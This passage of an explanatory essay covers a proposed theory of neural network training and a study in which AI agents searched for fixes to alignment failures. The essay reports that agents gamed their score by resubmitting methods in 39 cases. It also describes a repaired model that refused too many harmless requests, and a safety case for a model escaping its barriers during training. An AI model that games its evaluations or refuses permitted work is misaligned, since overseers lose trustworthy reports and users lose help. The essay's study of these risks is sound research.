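Nguyen also explains why it might be hard to develop a theory of neural networks. In most sciences, people can tell whether a question is about atoms, cells or whole organisms, but the cause of a network's behaviour might lie in single neurons, interactions between layers, the course of training, the data, or several of these at once. Many of the features a network learns also don't match any concept we have, whereas physicists can describe an electron by its mass and spin. Several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and the network's computation may have no description short enough for a person to follow.

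The objection that randomness makes a theory of training impossible is weaker, because thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to deal with random processes, as Biderman and colleagues point out. They expect theories of AI to be approximate and limited in scope, and ask only that these theories guide expectations and interventions better than descriptions of finished models do.

How much the complexity matters depends on what the theory is about. We can calculate the pressure of a bottle of gas from its temperature, volume and amount, even though nobody can follow every molecule. Simon and colleagues hope to find similar laws for training.

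### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". In physics, mechanics describes how forces move objects, and in training, gradients move a network's parameters. They mostly want to predict averages over many parameters or examples, and give five lines of evidence that this is possible:

| Evidence | Example in AI | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
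| Simplified cases that people can solve exactly | Networks with no nonlinear steps | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that make the mathematics easier | Networks of infinite width | A gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Settings that researchers can understand separately | Learning rates that transfer across widths | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be turbulent |
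| Behaviour that different systems share | Different image generators that turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture | Different materials that behave alike near a phase transition |

A network with no nonlinear steps can be as simple as two weights, a and b, that multiply the input one after the other. Suppose it should learn to multiply by s, and its loss is ½(s − ab)². If the weights start equal, with a product of 0.001, and training takes very small steps, the product reaches half of s after a time of

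ln(s/0.001 − 1) / (2s)

This is about 1.0 for a strong pattern with s = 4 and about 3.5 for a weak one with s = 1, so a network learning both will learn the strong pattern first. The formula doesn't apply to ordinary networks, but they also often learn simpler rules before more complicated ones.

Another example is sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. For a single parameter θ with loss ½hθ², the sharpness is h, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. Gradient descent converges only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 when η is 0.1. At that learning rate, a sharpness of 15 means each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so θ settles towards zero. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so it swings back and forth ever more widely.

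Researchers found that real networks can keep training at this boundary. Their sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Theorists have since explained that it stops there because the loss of a real network isn't a simple bowl, and the growing swings push the parameters towards flatter regions. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The result is also for gradient descent that uses all the data at every step, whereas language model developers use small batches.

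Simon and colleagues set seven standards for learning mechanics. It should start from the basic facts of training, be mathematical, and make predictions that simple experiments can check. It should describe the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights together, and be simple enough to give insight. It should be useful to engineers. It should also state where it stops working, which matters to a developer deciding whether a formula covers the next training run.

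They concede that the networks theorists understand are very primitive compared with large language models, and that working up to those models will take a long time. Until then, they expect useful theories of parts of the process, such as how to set the learning rate. They also accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. People train networks to distinguish dogs from cats in photographs because nobody can write down a formula that does it.

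They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on networks' internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Goblins fall under psychology in this comparison, so even a successful learning mechanics might not predict them. The sceptics' doubts are therefore more convincing about behaviour than about loss or learning rates, and behaviour is what Biderman and colleagues most want to predict.

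### Automated researchers

If AI systems could reliably find training methods that work, people might not need to understand those methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI systems can already find such methods. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, and for each picked a small open model that showed it.

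Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Other agents had first surveyed the published research. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions as training data.

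The score combined three to five safety tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and then took the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that improve every test. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one test and 4% on another, the ordinary average is 42%, but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.04), or about 18%. A method that fails to improve one of the tests scores zero.

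The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, though by very different amounts. For sycophancy, the best method closed only 26% of the gap. All ten chosen methods also made the model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that caused a statistically significant loss of ability, but their test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

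### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the problems. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This wasn't an equal contest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the method with the best score also exaggerates how good it is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would on average look about 5 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26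 of these an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope that chance would give it a better score.

In a better comparison, some teams of agents started from a human idea and others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well over 30 runs each. But the agents that chose their own direction had still read the published research, most of it presumably by people, and people had chosen the problems and the tests. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on an approach that human researchers had already published.

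### Whether the methods carried over

Chen and colleagues kept one safety test for each problem hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method improved results on the hidden test for all ten problems. The improvements also held in larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

They then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates situations meant to make another misbehave. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the score for following instructions hidden in documents or other data fell from 8.7 to 2.1, and the score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7. These results are better evidence than the agents' own scores, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

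The methods probably carried over because the agents had to satisfy several tests at once. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one test of resistance to hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On one related test it closed only 2% of the gap, and on another it made the model worse (−12%). Three teams that each worked on a single test of harmful requests had similar trouble. Chen and colleagues write that how well a method generalises depends on the test chosen, which is "hard to foresee before running the experiment". Someone who understood the methods should be able to predict, at least partly, how well they would generalise from a given test.

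### Whether anyone knows why they work

The agents had to explain each method in writing before seeing its results. One method for reducing deception trained a model on pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The agent reasoned that whether the model agreed with the statement or corrected it could then depend only on whether the statement was true. This is a causal hypothesis, and researchers could test it by breaking up the pairs while keeping the rest of the data the same.

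For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues did test which ingredients mattered, by restricting what the agents could use:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The large difference came from changing what the model was trained to do, and more freedom over the data didn't help by itself. But each row is a single run on one problem, and the experiment, like Lind's trial of lemons, shows that something helps without explaining how it works.

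The agents' work was mostly search rather than design, because they tried many methods, kept those that scored well, and needed a new search for each problem. Biderman and colleagues warn that automating research in this way may only produce models faster, while leaving people unable to predict when those models will fail.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to check, AI systems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing faults that existing tests can measure, so their success doesn't show that agents could be trusted with research that is harder to check.

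Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to work with AI systems on the theory of deep learning than AI is to solve it alone. The finding that human ideas didn't help the agents is some evidence against this, but it applies only to finding methods, not to building theories. They argue more convincingly that people will have to oversee AI systems unless we are willing to let the systems police themselves, and that a theory people can follow would help.

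### Fixing urgent harms first

Simon and colleagues expect that answering the main open questions in learning mechanics will take up to a decade. Millions of people already use AI models, so a developer who finds that a model encourages self-harm can't wait that long. Repairs may also be getting easier. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% may overstate the model's safety.

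Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term repairs are often necessary, and want a science of training to supplement them. But they also blame recurring problems, such as users getting round a model's safety training, on the habit of fixing models after their initial training. This goes further than the evidence, because intervening earlier doesn't remove every weakness. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

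Their better argument concerns how long repairs last. The filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with ordinary safety training do. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Quick repairs also depend on having a test for the fault. Chen and colleagues note that their agents have nothing to work on when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. Even with a test, the agents may improve the score in an unwanted way. When they worked on a list of ten safety problems all at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring version refused too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this problem and rejected that version. The best version they accepted scored less than half as high.

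### A safety case for a training run

One way to require more foresight is to ask developers for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Developers would have to make a safety case for a training run before the finished model exists, so they couldn't rely on tests of that model.

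Suppose a developer has to argue that a model won't break into outside systems while it is being trained. The developer could support this in several ways, which need different abilities:

- **Prediction:** the model won't become capable enough to get past the barriers around it.
- **Intervention:** early signs will show that the model is heading towards such behaviour, and the developer can correct the run in time.
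- **Design:** the training procedure reliably produces models that don't try to break in.

Developers need some ability to predict in every case. Even a developer who relies entirely on barriers must estimate how capable the model will become, because barriers that contain one model may not contain the next. Stopping a run takes less understanding than correcting it, but the developer still must know which signs to watch for and how much warning they give. Since developers can forecast loss much better than abilities, a careful safety case today would need barriers strong enough for a model much more capable than the one they expect.

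### What would change people's minds

A contest could help settle whether trial and measurement are enough. An outsider would give two teams the same amount of computation and a target property that neither had worked on, such as a precise rate of some harmless habit. One team would search for a training recipe, possibly with automated researchers, and the other would have to calculate its recipe from a theory. The outsider would then repeat the contest with a different target and model. If the searchers kept winning, without worse side effects, Biderman and colleagues would have a weaker practical case for theory. If the theorists usually succeeded at the first attempt while the searchers needed hundreds, developers would have a good reason to invest in theory.

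People who think networks are too complicated for a theory of training should become less confident if theorists can calculate the exponents of scaling laws for realistic models from the data, architecture and training method. Simon and colleagues call this a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. To change these people's minds about behaviour, theorists would have to predict something like the goblin rate in a new kind of run. Simon and colleagues should lose confidence if their open questions remain unanswered after a decade of work. One of their working assumptions is that finite networks are imperfect approximations of infinite ones. They say it would be refuted if someone showed that being finite brings a general benefit nothing else can provide.

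The most useful test of automated research would use problems whose answers the organisers know but the reviewers don't. It would show how often the agents' serious errors get past the reviewers, and so how much reason there is to fear false confidence even when scores on existing tests are good. The agents could also predict, before any training, which of their methods will work on a larger model or a hidden test. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the agents had learned more than which methods score well, though people might still not understand why those methods work.

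Researchers could compare quick repairs with changes made earlier in training by spending the same amount on each, then putting all the models through the same long period of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. If the repairs lasted as well as the earlier changes, developers could reasonably keep making them. If the repairs faded while the earlier changes lasted, studying training would itself be a way to reduce urgent harms.
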